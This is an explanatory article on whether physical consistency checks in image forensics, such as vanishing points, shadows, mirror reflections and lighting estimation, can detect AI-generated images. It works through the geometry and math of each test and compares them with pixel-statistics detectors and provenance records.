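# Can physical consistency checks keep up with AI-generated images?

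## What a physical consistency check tests

A physical consistency check tests whether an image could have come from one real scene. An examiner picks out features that physics constrains, such as shadows or parallel edges, and works out whether a single camera and a single arrangement of lights could have produced all of them. Researchers developed these checks to expose photographs altered by hand. Examiners now also apply them to images from image generators, which are trained models that produce or edit images from a text prompt or an input picture.

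Much of the early work came from Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Longreads (2026), Farid turned to physics partly because of a well-known forgery from the 2004 US presidential election, which showed the candidate John Kerry next to the actress Jane Fonda. Such a composite joins photographs taken at different times and in different light, so even if a careful forger hides the seam, the light on one person may not match the light on the other.

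### How a camera and a generator each make a picture

When a camera takes a picture, light from the sun or a lamp scatters off surfaces in the scene, and a small part of it passes through the lens onto a sensor, a grid of cells that each measure the light they receive. In the idealised textbook camera, every ray passes through one point, the viewpoint, so each cell receives light from one direction only. If an object lies at distance *Z* in front of the viewpoint and *X* to the side, its image falls at *fX/Z* from the centre of the picture, where *f* is the distance from the viewpoint to the sensor. Doubling the object's distance therefore halves the size of its image. Straight edges stay straight unless the lens bends them, and the same lights shape the shading and shadows of everything in view, all of this without any effort by the photographer. The camera also leaves its own traces, including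 sensor noise and, usually, the effects of JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make the file smaller.

Many image generators work by diffusion. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’*, an account of a talk by Farid, explains that developers train the model by adding random noise to real images. Over billions of attempts, the model learns to turn a noisy image back into a normal-looking one that fits a text description. To make a new picture, the software starts from noise and applies the model repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time, until an image that matches the prompt remains.

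Usually nothing in this procedure represents a lamp, a mirror or the position of a camera. Training rewards good guesses about pixels. A model can still learn a good deal about shadows, because a picture with a plausible shadow is a better guess than a picture without one. But moving a shadow the last few degrees, to where the lamp would have cast it, changes few pixels and probably adds little reward.

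Farid points out in *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections* that older computer graphics software, unlike AI image generators, builds a three-dimensional model of the scene, its lights and a virtual camera, and calculates the picture from them. Shadows and reflections are correct because the software computes them from the same geometry that governs a photograph.

### Three ways to tell them apart

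One approach ignores what the picture shows. A pixel-statistics detector is a classifier that searches for traces of generation in noise, texture or frequency patterns. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) traces this line of work from CNNSpot, a classifier that learned from the images of a single generator and then recognised the output of others of the same type. Later researchers found traces in the frequency spectrum and in the relations between neighbouring pixels, which generators disturb when they enlarge a small internal image to full size. (Other detectors build on general-purpose image encoders, which also respond to content, and some recent ones use a language model to explain the verdict.)

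A pixel-statistics detector typically needs training images that resemble those it will meet, and the traces it looks for must survive until the image reaches it. The first condition matters a great deal. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) speculate from their analyses to date that the company's own detectors are roughly 95% accurate for known generators when nobody is trying to evade detection. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision (the share of flagged images that really are generated) below 70% on difficult test sets.

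A second approach relies on provenance records, which are signed data or a watermark stating where an image came from and how it was edited. Under the C2PA standard, maintained by a coalition of companies and other organisations, a camera or program attaches a cryptographically signed list of statements about the file's origin and edits. Any later tampering invalidates the signature. A watermark hides information in slight changes to the pixels, and matching software can read it.

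Provenance depends on cooperation. Adoption of C2PA is voluntary, and a watermark is present only if whoever generated the image put it there, as Tech Planet's *Cómo identificar una imagen generada por inteligencia artificial* (2026) explains. Platforms then have to preserve and display the record. Young and colleagues expect that malicious images from open-source models will carry no such marks and that sophisticated attackers will be able to strip or undermine them. A valid record also doesn't prove that an image is truthful, since its value depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. Provenance can't determine whether an image without a record is real or generated, and such an image may be a genuine photograph from an ordinary camera.

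Physical consistency checks work without sample images from the generator or anyone's cooperation, but they need a picture with enough identifiable shadows, edges or reflections to measure. So far, most have also needed a person to mark these features. For example, the shadow test in *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) requires an analyst to match points in shadow with the parts of objects that could have cast them. It also assumes an undistorted lens and one dominant light. Such a test would have almost nothing to measure in a picture of a face against a plain wall on an overcast day.

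Examiners combine the approaches where they can. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) writes guidance for forensic laboratories. Its *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (version 2.0, 2025) tells examiners to study both the file, including its metadata, format and sensor noise, and the scene, including its lighting, scale, perspective and physics.

### Why examiners value physical evidence

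An expert witness has to give reasons. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid describes testifying in court by pointing to specific artifacts, since a judge and jury cannot be asked to accept that an image is fake based only on a computer's output. A physical check suits this setting well because the examiner can draw the lines on a print and a juror can repeat the work with a ruler. Kee and colleagues argue that their method shifts the dispute from whether the lighting looks right, which people judge badly, to whether the analyst matched each shadow to the correct part of an object.

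Pixel traces can also serve as evidence of this kind. In the talk that PetaPixel reports, Farid showed a star-like pattern in the noise of a generated image. But viewers have to trust the expert that cameras leave no such pattern, whereas they can trace a line from a shadow to a lamp themselves.

Kee and colleagues note that shadows and lighting effects also survive compression and downsizing, so an examiner can work with poor copies. JPEG compression first removes fine detail, which includes many pixel traces. A long shadow remains, but at low resolution the examiner can't place its edges as exactly, which makes the test less powerful.

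The size of this advantage in 2026 depends on the rival detector. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared five detectors on images from 20 sets, using balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on generated ones. When the JPEG quality setting fell from 100 to 30, a detector called GAPL dropped from 91.3% to 74.7% and another, DDA, from 85.0% to 70.5%. The paper's own detector, CuRe, dropped only from 92.8% to 90.4%. Halving the size of the images barely affected GAPL or CuRe.

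Compression also had mixed effects in other tests from the same year. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of text-heavy images from the generator GPT-Image-2, the best detector relied at least partly on fine detail, and compression hurt it more than any other operation tested. *DailyBench* (2026), which covers several current generators, also attributes the drop in performance under compression to suppressed high-frequency traces, yet one detector still reached 81.7% accuracy on images from FLUX.2 at JPEG quality 50. The old argument that compression destroys pixel evidence therefore still applies to many detectors, but no longer to the best ones. As a result, the case for physical checks depends more than it did in 2013 on their ability to explain a verdict.

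### What a failure shows, and what a pass shows

The shadow test checks whether a single light could have cast all the shadows in an image. Each shadow limits where the light could have been, and software searches for a position that satisfies every limit. If there is none, Kee and colleagues treat that as evidence of tampering. If there is one, they conclude only that the shadows are physically plausible. They applied the test to a photograph of the 1969 moon landing whose shadows conspiracy theorists had called impossible, and found the shadows consistent with a single light. That result counters the conspiracy theorists' argument, but it does not by itself establish where the photograph was taken.

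A false picture can pass in several ways. Kee and colleagues altered the shadow of a toy robot by sliding it along the rays from the lamp, and the image passed. It also passed when they rotated an apple and left its shadow where it was, because the analyst's limits were loose. In their simulations, a light position chosen at random satisfied a single limit with a median probability of 0.73, five limits with a probability of 0.10 and twenty with 0.01. Passing on one shadow is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. A picture is unlikely to pass on twenty by luck, but a forger who knows the test can use it to correct the picture before releasing it. A good computer-graphics rendering also passes, as does an unaltered photograph of a staged event.

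A failure is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the picture is not a single unaltered exposure of the kind the test assumes, not that AI generated it. Someone may have edited the picture by hand, or the scene may have had two lamps. Cropping can also cause a failure, because it can shift the optical centre away from its normal position near the middle of the frame. American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* cautions that a large deviation is suspicious only if nobody has cropped the image.

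Forensic guidance has the same asymmetry. Under the SWGDE guide, an examiner who detects alterations may conclude that an image is not authentic, but one who finds none can say at most that manipulation is unlikely. Farid writes in *From the darkroom to generative AI* that nobody can distinguish a flawless fake from an authentic image.

The asymmetry between a failure and a pass depends on the check's error rates, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a check fails 60 of every 100 generated images and 2 of every 100 real photographs. A failure then multiplies the odds that an image is generated by 30 (60 divided by 2), and a pass multiplies them by about 0.4 (40 divided by 98). Now suppose generators improve until only 10 in 100 of their images fail. A pass then multiplies the odds by about 0.92 (90 divided by 98), which makes it almost worthless as evidence. A failure multiplies them by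 only 5, even though the check still fails just 2 in 100 real photographs. As generators improve, the error rate on real photographs matters more.

Mistaking a real photograph for an AI-generated one is a false alarm. In the Scientific American interview, Farid compares frequent false alarms to car alarms, which people soon ignore. A platform that screened a million real photographs with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

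Researchers often summarise a detector with a different number, the AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspect than a random real image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On images from one older generator, *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.822 for one method and 0.545 for another. The AUC does not determine the false-alarm rate, which depends on how suspect an image must be before someone acts on it. The AUC can also rise for reasons other than better detection. The same paper reports that one detector appeared to improve when images were compressed, partly because the real photographs in one test collection were already JPEG files.

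### Four questions about keeping up

Whether physical consistency checks can keep up with image generators depends on four questions, and a favourable answer to one does not guarantee favourable answers to the others.

1. **Do the constraints hold for every real photograph?** The geometry is exact for an ideal camera. Real pictures come through imperfect lenses, people crop them, and an analyst marks the points by hand. Each of these can produce a false alarm.

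2. **Do generators break the constraints measurably?** The error has to exceed the uncertainty in the analyst's own measurements. In an image from DALL·E 2, a 2022 model from OpenAI, Farid found inconsistent shadows, and reflections that were mismatched or missing. Generators have changed a great deal since then.

3. **Will generators stop breaking them?** In the same article Farid wrote that it might be just a matter of time before generators learned full perspective consistency. The abstract of a more recent profile, by Kupferschmidt (2026), in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back*, describes sophisticated fakes as an increasing test of physical and geometric methods.

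4. **Will anyone carry out the check?** Five people whom Kee and colleagues trained for an hour needed 30 minutes on average to analyse one picture. Farid, in *Passive versus active photo forensics in the age of AI and social media*, concluded that tests which depend on a person matching points by hand cannot be applied to the daily torrent of uploads. Generators could go on making detectable errors for years in images that nobody measures.

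## Vanishing points, shadows and reflections as geometric tests

In all three classic geometric tests, an examiner draws lines on a picture and checks whether they meet at one point. In the vanishing-point test, the lines follow edges that are parallel in the scene. In the shadow test, each line joins a point in a shadow to the part of an object that cast it, and in the reflection test, each line joins a point to its mirror image. With an ideal camera, the lines in each set would meet exactly, but lines drawn on a real photograph never do, so much of the work is deciding how large a miss a genuine photograph could produce.

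### Why parallel edges meet in a picture

Place the camera's viewpoint at the origin, with the *Z* axis along the direction in which the camera points, and measure the focal length *f* in pixels. A scene point (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) then appears at (*fX/Z*, *fY/Z*), counted from the optical centre, with *y* increasing upwards. Now take a straight edge that passes through (*X₀*, *Y₀*, *Z₀*) in the direction (*dx*, *dy*, *dz*). A point that has moved a distance *t* along the edge, in units of that direction, appears at

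*x* = *f* (*X₀* + *t·dx*) / (*Z₀* + *t·dz*)
*y* = *f* (*Y₀* + *t·dy*) / (*Z₀* + *t·dz*)

As *t* grows, the starting point matters less, and the image approaches the vanishing point, (*f·dx/dz*, *f·dy/dz*). McGill University's lecture notes *Vanishing points* (2009) point out that this result depends only on the edge's direction, not its position. All edges with the same direction therefore converge on the same point, whether they belong to a floor, a shelf or a distant building. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a more visual explanation. Of all the lines in space that run in one direction, exactly one passes through the viewpoint. That line appears end-on in the image, as a single point, and the images of the others converge on it.

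If *dz* is zero, the edge runs parallel to the sensor and the formula has no finite answer. Such edges stay parallel in the picture. For example, the vertical edges of a building stay parallel when the camera is level but converge when the photographer tilts it upwards.

Suppose *f* is 1000 pixels and three edges run in the direction (1, 0, 2), through the points (0, −1, 4), (0, 1, 4) and (0, −2, 4). Their vanishing point is (1000 × 1/2, 1000 × 0/2), or (500, 0). The three points appear in the image at (0, −250), (0, 250) and (0, −500). From there, the first edge rises at 26.6°, the second falls at the same angle and the third rises at 45°, and all three lines meet at (500, 0).

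If a generator draws the third edge from the same starting point at 42° instead of 45°, the line rises only 450 pixels by *x* = 500 and passes 50 pixels below the vanishing point. The three lines then enclose a thin triangle, with corners near (500, 0), (536, −18) and (624, 62), instead of meeting at one point.

The vanishing points of all directions within one plane lie on a straight line in the picture. These directions satisfy *a·dx* + *b·dy* + *c·dz* = 0 for some fixed *a*, *b* and *c*. Multiplying by *f* and dividing by *dz* gives the equation of the line, *ax* + *by* + *cf* = 0. This is the plane's vanishing line, and parallel planes share it. For level surfaces it is the horizon. The camera in the example is level, so its horizon is the line *y* = 0, and every level edge in the room must have its vanishing point there.

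This second constraint helps with edges that only look parallel. In the example, installing a kitchen worktop one degree out of line with the floor tiles would move its vanishing point along the horizon from 500 to 522, and five degrees would move it to 614. Neither shift is suspicious, since real rooms are not perfectly square, but a level worktop cannot have a vanishing point well above or below the horizon. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied this reasoning to kitchens generated by DALL·E 2. The floor tiles' vanishing points were consistent to within a few pixels. The worktop's vanishing point missed both the tiles' vanishing point and the floor's vanishing line, so a slightly crooked worktop could not explain the error. *ControlVP* (2025), which introduces a tool for repairing such errors, describes the same weakness in later generators such as SDXL.

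### How large a miss is too large

Any two lines in an image meet somewhere unless they are parallel in it, so a vanishing-point test needs at least three lines. The textbook chapter *Single-view Geometry* warns that edges not parallel in the scene still cross in the image, and that small errors in placing lines keep edges that are parallel in the scene from crossing at a single point.

Farid deals with the second problem by calculating the point that lies closest to all the lines. Let line *i* pass through the point **p**ᵢ, and let **n**ᵢ be an arrow of length 1 perpendicular to it. The distance from a candidate point **v** to the line is then the size of **n**ᵢ · (**v** − **p**ᵢ), and the best candidate minimises the sum of the squared distances:

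*E*(**v**) = Σ [**n**ᵢ · (**v** − **p**ᵢ)]²

Setting the derivative to zero gives **v** = (Σ **n**ᵢ**n**ᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ **n**ᵢ**n**ᵢᵀ**p**ᵢ, which only requires inverting a two-by-two matrix. For the three lines above, with the third at 42°, the best point is about (525, −7). It is 17 pixels from the first line, 5 from the second and 15 from the third. The first line is the farthest away even though its slope is correct, so with only three lines, the calculation can reveal a conflict but cannot identify the wrong line. More edges help because most of them will agree with each other.

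Whether a miss of 17 pixels matters depends on how accurately the examiner could place the lines. If the examiner marks each end of a segment one pixel off, in opposite directions across the line, the segment turns by arctan(2/*L*), where *L* is its length. A 40-pixel segment would turn by about 2.9°, so these errors could explain almost all of the 3° tilt in the example. The third edge measures 236 pixels in the picture between depths 4 and 6, so the same errors would turn it by only about 0.5°, too little to explain the tilt.

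An angular error also shifts the line more the further it is extended. If the 40-pixel segment lies at the near end of the third edge, its 2.9° error shifts the line by about 34 pixels at the vanishing point, compared with about 5 pixels for the 236-pixel segment. Tracing an edge for as long as it stays visible and straight therefore helps reduce the error.

Other fields treat this statistically. *Fast Projective Image Rectification for Planar Objects with Manhattan Structure* (2019) assumes that the marked ends of each segment scatter around their true positions in a bell curve, and looks for the vanishing point that makes the observed ends most probable. In robotics, *Direct Monocular Odometry Using Points and Lines* (2017) calculates how a one-pixel uncertainty at each end affects the equation of the line, and likewise concludes that longer lines are more certain. An examiner could do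 the same by stating the likely marking error, calculating the misses it would cause, and comparing them with the misses in the picture.

A small shift in a line can also move a crossing point a long way when the lines meet at a narrow angle. If two lines cross at an angle φ and one of them shifts sideways by *e* pixels, the crossing moves by *e*/sin φ. A 5-pixel shift moves it 15 pixels at 20°, but 191 pixels at 1.5°.

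The best measurements of this effect concern a related test, which locates the optical centre (principal point) of the picture. The test uses the vanishing points **v**₁, **v**₂ and **v**₃ of three mutually perpendicular directions, such as the length, width and height of a room. For perpendicular directions, the projection formula gives **v**₁·**v**₂ = −*f*², and likewise for the other two pairs. Subtracting one equation from another gives **v**₁·(**v**₂ − **v**₃) = 0, so the line from the optical centre to one vanishing point is perpendicular to the line through the other two. The optical centre is therefore the point where the three altitudes of the triangle formed by the vanishing points meet.

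Iuliani, Fanfani and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability assessment of principal point estimates for forensic applications*, asked 25 people to mark three lines for each of three vanishing points on each of 12 photographs. They graded the photographs by minimum vanishing angle, which they found by taking the widest angle between any two lines for each vanishing point and keeping the smallest of the three. When this angle was below 1.5°, the estimates of the optical centre had a horizontal standard deviation of 436 pixels, compared with 39 pixels between 1.5° and 4° and 30 pixels above 4°.

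Iuliani and colleagues labelled a picture as cropped if its estimated optical centre lay too far from the middle of the frame. With the same tolerance, this wrongly flagged 3% of the estimates from uncropped photographs in the middle group and 73% of those in the narrow-angle group. A frontal view of a building, or one taken from far away with a long lens, may contain too little perspective for the test to work.

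Extra lines did not compensate for narrow angles. In simulations with an angle of 5°, going from two lines per vanishing point to five reduced the error in locating the point only from 18.6 to 17.0 pixels, whereas two lines at 20° reduced it to 6.0. Extra lines are still useful for revealing contradictions.

The same study gives some direct support to the claim that geometric evidence survives compression. Iuliani and colleagues uploaded a photograph to Facebook at low quality, which shrank it from 2592 × 1944 pixels to 972 × 729 and from 1.4 megabytes to 80 kilobytes. The test still detected cropping about as well as before with wide angles, but its AUC for slight crops with narrow angles fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

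The optical centre can also expose an inserted object that passes the ordinary vanishing-point test. Iuliani and colleagues pasted a police box beside a palace so that one set of the box's edges shared a vanishing point with the building. They then calculated the optical centre separately from the box and from the palace, and the two positions were far apart.

### Shadows and the position of the light

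A point on the edge of a shadow, the point on the object that casts it, and the light source lie on one straight line in space. An ideal camera keeps straight lines straight, so the images of these three points also lie on one line. Lines drawn from several shadow points through the matching object points must therefore meet at the image of the light source, which usually falls outside the frame.

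For a lamp, this point is the projection of its position. The sun is so far away that its rays are practically parallel, so the point is their vanishing point. The shape of the ground does not matter in either case. In a street scene from Farid's *Photo Forensics* (2015), part of a road sign's shadow falls on the wall of a building, and the line from that part of the shadow through the sign still leads to the sun.

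*American Scientist* describes how the shadow test was applied to *Golden Eagle Snatches Kid*, a 2012 video that drew tens of millions of viewers. Lines from the shadows of the eagle and the child were inconsistent with those from the rest of the park. The makers had added a computer-generated eagle and child to real footage.

The corners of a box or the tip of a lamp post are easy to match to their shadows, but points on a shoulder or a bush are not, and a line through the wrong pair of points could make a genuine photograph fail. Kee and colleagues therefore replaced exact lines with ranges. The analyst selects a point in the shadow and draws two lines from it that comfortably enclose every part of the object that could have cast the shadow there. The light must lie somewhere in the wedge between those lines, which continues past the object and beyond the frame.

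Attached shadows, which form where a surface curves away from the light, also limit where the light can be. On a ball lit from the left, the bright side ends at a boundary called the terminator, where the surface is edge-on to the light. A line along this boundary divides the picture in two, and a light in front of the camera must lie in the half on the bright side. This half-plane constraint is much looser than a good wedge, but attached shadows are common and appear even in the folds of a shirt.

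The remaining task is to find out whether one position satisfies every wedge and half-plane. If **x** is the unknown position of the light in the picture, each boundary line contributes an inequality

**n** · (**x** − **p**) ≥ 0

where **p** is a point on the line and **n** is an arrow pointing to the permitted side. A half-plane supplies one inequality and a wedge supplies two. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best solution to a problem with constraints of this form. The program lets each inequality fail by some amount *s*, called slack, so that **n** · (**x** − **p**) ≥ −*s*, and then searches for the position with the smallest total slack. A total of zero means that some position satisfies all the constraints. Anything above zero means that no position does.

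When the light is behind the camera, the order along the line is object, shadow, projected light, instead of the shadow, object, light order for a light in front. Each wedge therefore has to open in the opposite direction from the shadow point. Suppose the sun is above, to the right and behind, in the direction (1, 2, −2). With *f* = 1000, the projection formula places it at (−500, −1000), below and to the left, and the shadows run towards this point. An object point at (0, 0, 5) casts its shadow on ground two units below the camera at (−1, −2, 7). The shadow appears in the image at (−143, −286), between the object and the projected sun.

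A meeting point below the frame is not in itself a sign of forgery. Because the analyst may not know where the light was, the program tries to solve the problem twice, reversing every inequality the second time. The picture fails only if neither version has a solution.

Suppose one attached shadow requires the light to be at least 200 pixels to the right of the centre, and another requires it to be at most 100 pixels to the right. No light in front of the camera satisfies both, and the smallest possible total slack is 100 pixels. For a light behind the camera, the constraints reverse to at most 200 and at least 100. A light that projects to 150 satisfies them, so the picture passes. Now suppose a third shadow requires at most 250. Its reversed constraint is at least 250, which contradicts the first shadow's reversed constraint of at most 200. No light in front of or behind the camera then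 satisfies all three constraints, so the picture fails.

A light directly above or beside the camera is an intermediate case. Its lines are parallel in the picture, so a program that looks for their crossing point has trouble. Wedges avoid this problem because they widen with distance and so still overlap.

When an image fails the test, the program looks for a small set of constraints that contradict each other. It starts with two chosen at random and adds more until no solution remains. It repeats this from other starting points and keeps the smallest set. An expert can then show a court two or three conflicting shadows instead of thirty lines.

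Kee and colleagues measured the test's power by simulating about a million composites in which some of seven objects were lit from a different position than the rest. With 10 constraints, the two light directions had to differ by 100° for the test to catch 80% of the composites. The required difference fell to 35° with 20 constraints and 10° with 50. The test rejected none of the authentic scenes in the simulation. Human analysts are less dependable. One of the five people the researchers trained used an invalid constraint, though he still reached the right verdict and corrected the mistake when they asked him about it.

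A light visible in the picture makes the test stricter, since the region that satisfies the constraints must contain that light. Forensic Focus' *How To Reveal AI-Generated Images By Checking Shadows And Reflections*, which demonstrates software from the company Amped, includes generated images in which the shadows agreed with each other but not with the visible light. It also reports a Midjourney beach scene that passed with more than 20 constraints. In Amped's experience, generators did better with slightly blurred shadows than with sharp, complicated ones. The test itself may partly explain this, since analysts must draw a wider wedge when an edge is blurred.

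The shadow test assumes one dominant, compact light. When two lamps light the same object, it usually casts two shadows, so an examiner can tell that there is more than one light. This is harder to spot in a room where each lamp lights a different area, because each object casts only one shadow, but the shadows are still inconsistent with a single light. Farid advises restricting the test to regions that clearly share a light. *Exposing Photo Manipulation From Shading and Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2014) extended the linear program to shading, which lets examiners test surfaces without distinct shadows.

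### Reflections in flat mirrors

James O'Brien and Farid published the reflection test in 2012. It relies on the fact that a flat mirror places the image of every object directly behind its surface, as far behind as the object is in front. The lines joining points to their mirror images are therefore all perpendicular to the mirror. As Farid explains, this makes them parallel in the scene, so they must share a vanishing point in the picture.

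If the direction perpendicular to the mirror is (*nx*, *ny*, *nz*), the lines joining points to their reflections in the photograph meet at (*f·nx/nz*, *f·ny/nz*). Suppose *f* is again 1000 and the mirror lies in the plane *X* + 2*Z* = 20, which is perpendicular to (1, 0, 2). The reflection of the point (0, 1, 5) is then (4, 1, 13). The camera records the point at (0, 200) and its reflection at about (308, 77), and the line through the two passes through (500, 0). The point (1, −1, 4) and its reflection (5.4, −1, 12.8) give a line through the same place in the photograph.

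That is also the vanishing point of the three edges in the first example. If the mirror hangs flat on a wall, the floor edges that meet the wall at a right angle are parallel to the lines of reflection, so both sets must share a vanishing point. An image can therefore fail this test even when its reflections are consistent with each other. If the mirror is rectangular, its sides give two perpendicular directions and the lines of reflection give a third. An examiner can then calculate the optical centre from the mirror alone and, as American Scientist suggests, compare it with the centre calculated from the rest of the room.

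When a level camera photographs a still lake, the perpendicular to the water points straight up, so *nz* is zero and the lines joining trees to their reflections are vertical and parallel in the image. If the camera is tilted down towards the water, these lines converge.

The reflection test does not depend on the lighting, so it also works in a room with several lamps. It does require a flat reflective surface, such as a window, a mirror or a highly polished tabletop. On a curved surface, such as a car door or a spoon, the perpendicular direction changes from place to place, so the lines connecting objects to their reflections have no common vanishing point. Two mirrors at an angle to each other have separate vanishing points, and mixing their lines would produce a false alarm.

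The examiner also has to match points carefully here, because the camera and the mirror face different sides of an object. A person's nose may be visible only in the mirror and the back of the head only directly. Usable points appear in both views, such as the corner of a box or the tip of a cone. Farid adds that in some scenes the lines may be nearly parallel, so a slight error in choosing points moves their intersection a long way.

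### Photographs that depart from the ideal camera

Cropping does not affect whether lines meet, because it may change their pixel coordinates but not their positions relative to each other. Resizing the whole picture evenly or stretching it in one direction also preserves the meeting point, because straight lines stay straight. Cropping can upset the optical-centre test. Uneven stretching can too, because that test relies on right angles as well as straight lines.

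Lens distortion bends straight lines, so it affects every test in this group. An edge 1000 pixels long that bows by only 5 pixels in the middle changes direction by about 2.3° from one end to the other. An examiner who marks one end of one edge and the far end of another could mistake this change in direction for a geometric error. Standard software can estimate the distortion and remove it before the test. For shadows, Kee and colleagues mention the alternative of widening each wedge by as much as the lens could have displaced the points.

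A panorama breaks a more basic assumption, that the picture is a single exposure. The phone joins several exposures made at slightly different times and from different directions, so a moving person can appear in two poses. This happened in a photograph of the comedian Tessa Coates in a wedding dress, where her reflections in two mirrors did not match her or each other. An employee in an Apple shop attributed the mismatch to rare behaviour by the phone's software. PetaPixel's *Mystery of ‘One in a Million’ iPhone Photo Solved* (2023) reports a more plausible explanation from Faruk Korkmaz, a YouTuber. The picture measured 3,028 by 3,948 pixels, whereas an iPhone 12 normally produces 3,024 by 4,032, and Korkmaz concluded that the phone had been in panorama mode. The phone had not labelled the file as a panorama because the sweep was too short. Korkmaz reproduced the effect in a bathroom mirror.

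Coates's picture would fail a comparison of pose and reflection, even though it was neither forged nor AI-generated. The file's dimensions contained a clue to the reason, so it makes sense to examine the file before interpreting a geometric failure.

Phones also alter single exposures. In a very wide picture, correct perspective stretches objects near the edges. A small ball 50° from the centre appears about 1.6 times as long as it is wide, and a head is stretched similarly. In *Distortion-Free Wide-Angle Portraits on Camera*, Shih, Lai and Liang (2019) developed a correction that warps the picture around faces. *Practical Wide-Angle Portraits Correction with Deep Structured Models* (2021) describes the warp as combining ordinary perspective for the background with stereographic projection for faces, with a smooth transition between them. Stereographic projection keeps small shapes natural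 but bends long lines.

After such a correction, no single pinhole camera could have produced the whole picture. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that long edges very close to a face may be distorted. *Correcting Face Distortion in Wide-Angle Videos* (2021), which applies a similar correction to phone video, reports that a straight line can bend when the software fails to detect part of it. Edges far from any face should still be usable. A line from someone's chin to its shadow on a wall is riskier, because the software may have moved the chin and left the shadow in place. A line from a face to its reflection has the same problem, particularly if the phone detected only one of the two as a face.

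## Lighting and eye reflections as tests

Many pictures contain no mirror, sharp shadow or useful straight edges, but an examiner can still check the brightness of the objects in them. Skin, cloth and stone look brighter where they face a light, and a moist eye reflects the light as a small white spot. If two people really stood side by side, their shading and the spots in their eyes should be consistent with the same lights.

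### From the angle of a surface to its brightness

A perfectly matte surface looks equally bright from every viewpoint, and its brightness depends on how directly it faces the light. Let **n** be an arrow of length 1 that points straight out of the surface, called its normal. Let **l** be an arrow pointing towards a distant light, with a length that represents the light's strength. The brightness is then

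*I* = **l** · **n** + *A*

where *A* is the ambient light that arrives from all around. Farid (2022), in *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, starts from this formula and extends it to measure the lighting in DALL·E 2 images. The first term is largest where the surface faces the light, falls to half at 60° and reaches zero at 90°. Parts that turn further away receive only ambient light.

Most scenes have more than one lamp, and the sky, walls and ground also add light. A full description of this lighting could take millions of numbers, one for each direction. The shading on a matte surface depends on far fewer, because each point combines light from half of all directions, which blurs the detail.

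Spherical harmonics make this precise. They are standard patterns on a sphere, sorted into orders from coarse to fine, and any lighting environment is a weighted sum of them. Order zero is a single pattern, uniform light. Order one has three patterns, which run from left to right, top to bottom and front to back, and order two has five finer ones. A matte surface multiplies order zero by π, order one by 2π/3 and order two by π/4. Order three vanishes, and the factor for order four is only π/24 in size. The first nine patterns therefore describe the shading almost completely. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the components of **n** (to the right, upwards and along the camera's line of sight), the brightness is close to

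*I* = *c₁* + *c₂x* + *c₃y* + *c₄z* + *c₅xy* + *c₆xz* + *c₇yz* + *c₈*(*x*² − *y*²) + *c₉*(3*z*² − 1)

For a single distant lamp of strength 1, this formula gives a brightness of 1.06 where the surface faces the lamp, 0.46 at 60° and 0.09 at 90°. The correct values are 1, 0.5 and 0. *3D Lighting-Based Image Forgery Detection Using Shape-from-Shading* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2012) cites 87.5% as the share of light energy the first four terms can capture. For the single lamp, all nine terms capture 99.2%.

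The nine coefficients appear in the formula only as multipliers, so a program can find them by least squares from the brightness at nine or more points with known normals. Normals are easy to calculate on a ball. Halfway from the centre of its image to the edge, for instance, the normal is tilted 30° from the direction of the camera. For a face, the program needs to fit a three-dimensional model to get the normals.

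### Reading the light from an outline

In 2007, Micah Johnson and Farid found a way to avoid the three-dimensional model. Along the outline of a rounded object, such as a shoulder, the surface turns out of sight, so its normal is at a right angle to the line of sight. The normal's *z* component is therefore zero, and the examiner can find its direction by drawing a perpendicular to the outline in the picture.

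With *z* at zero, three of the nine terms disappear, and the last one becomes a constant that merges with the first. Five coefficients remain. If φ is the direction of the normal in the picture, counted anticlockwise from the right, the brightness along the outline is

*I*(φ) = *b₀* + *b₁* cos φ + *b₂* sin φ + *b₃* cos 2φ + *b₄* sin 2φ

*Handling Multiple Materials for Exposure of Digital Forgeries using 2-D Lighting Environments* (Riess, Unberath and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The examiner marks stretches of outline that the light reaches directly, leaving out folds that shade themselves. Software fits a smooth curve to each stretch to find the normals and estimates the brightness at the edge from nearby pixels. It then searches for the coefficients that best reproduce these brightnesses. The search penalizes large coefficients, most heavily for the two finest terms, so that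 noise does not dominate the result.

Suppose one person's outline has a brightness of 0.9 on the right, 0.7 at the top, 0.3 on the left and 0.3 at the bottom. Half the difference between right and left gives *b₁* = 0.3, and half the difference between top and bottom gives *b₂* = 0.2, so the main light comes from about 34° above the right-hand horizontal. If a second person's outline measures 0.4 on the right, 0.9 at the top, 0.6 on the left and 0.3 at the bottom, *b₁* is −0.1 and *b₂* is 0.3, which puts the light at 108°, slightly left of straight up. The two directions differ by about 75°. In a composite of two people that Riess and colleagues analysed, the estimates were 46.8° and 4.6°.

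### Other causes of light and dark

The fit treats every change in brightness along the outline as a change in the light. Riess and colleagues show how this can fail with an image of a man in a black T-shirt, lit from the top right. When they marked both the shirt and his bare arms, the program placed the light at the bottom right because it treated the black cloth as shaded. Two materials should be equally bright where their outlines face in nearly the same direction, so their correction multiplies one material's brightness values until the two match there. In their tests on photographs of people lit from known positions, this cut the median error by almost half.

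The correction needs places where the two materials face the same way, and each material must have an even colour. Make-up can break the second condition, since contouring darkens the sides of the face to imitate shading. Hair and patterned cloth are unsuitable. The model also assumes that doubling the light doubles the pixel value, which is false if a phone or a retoucher has brightened a face separately from its background.

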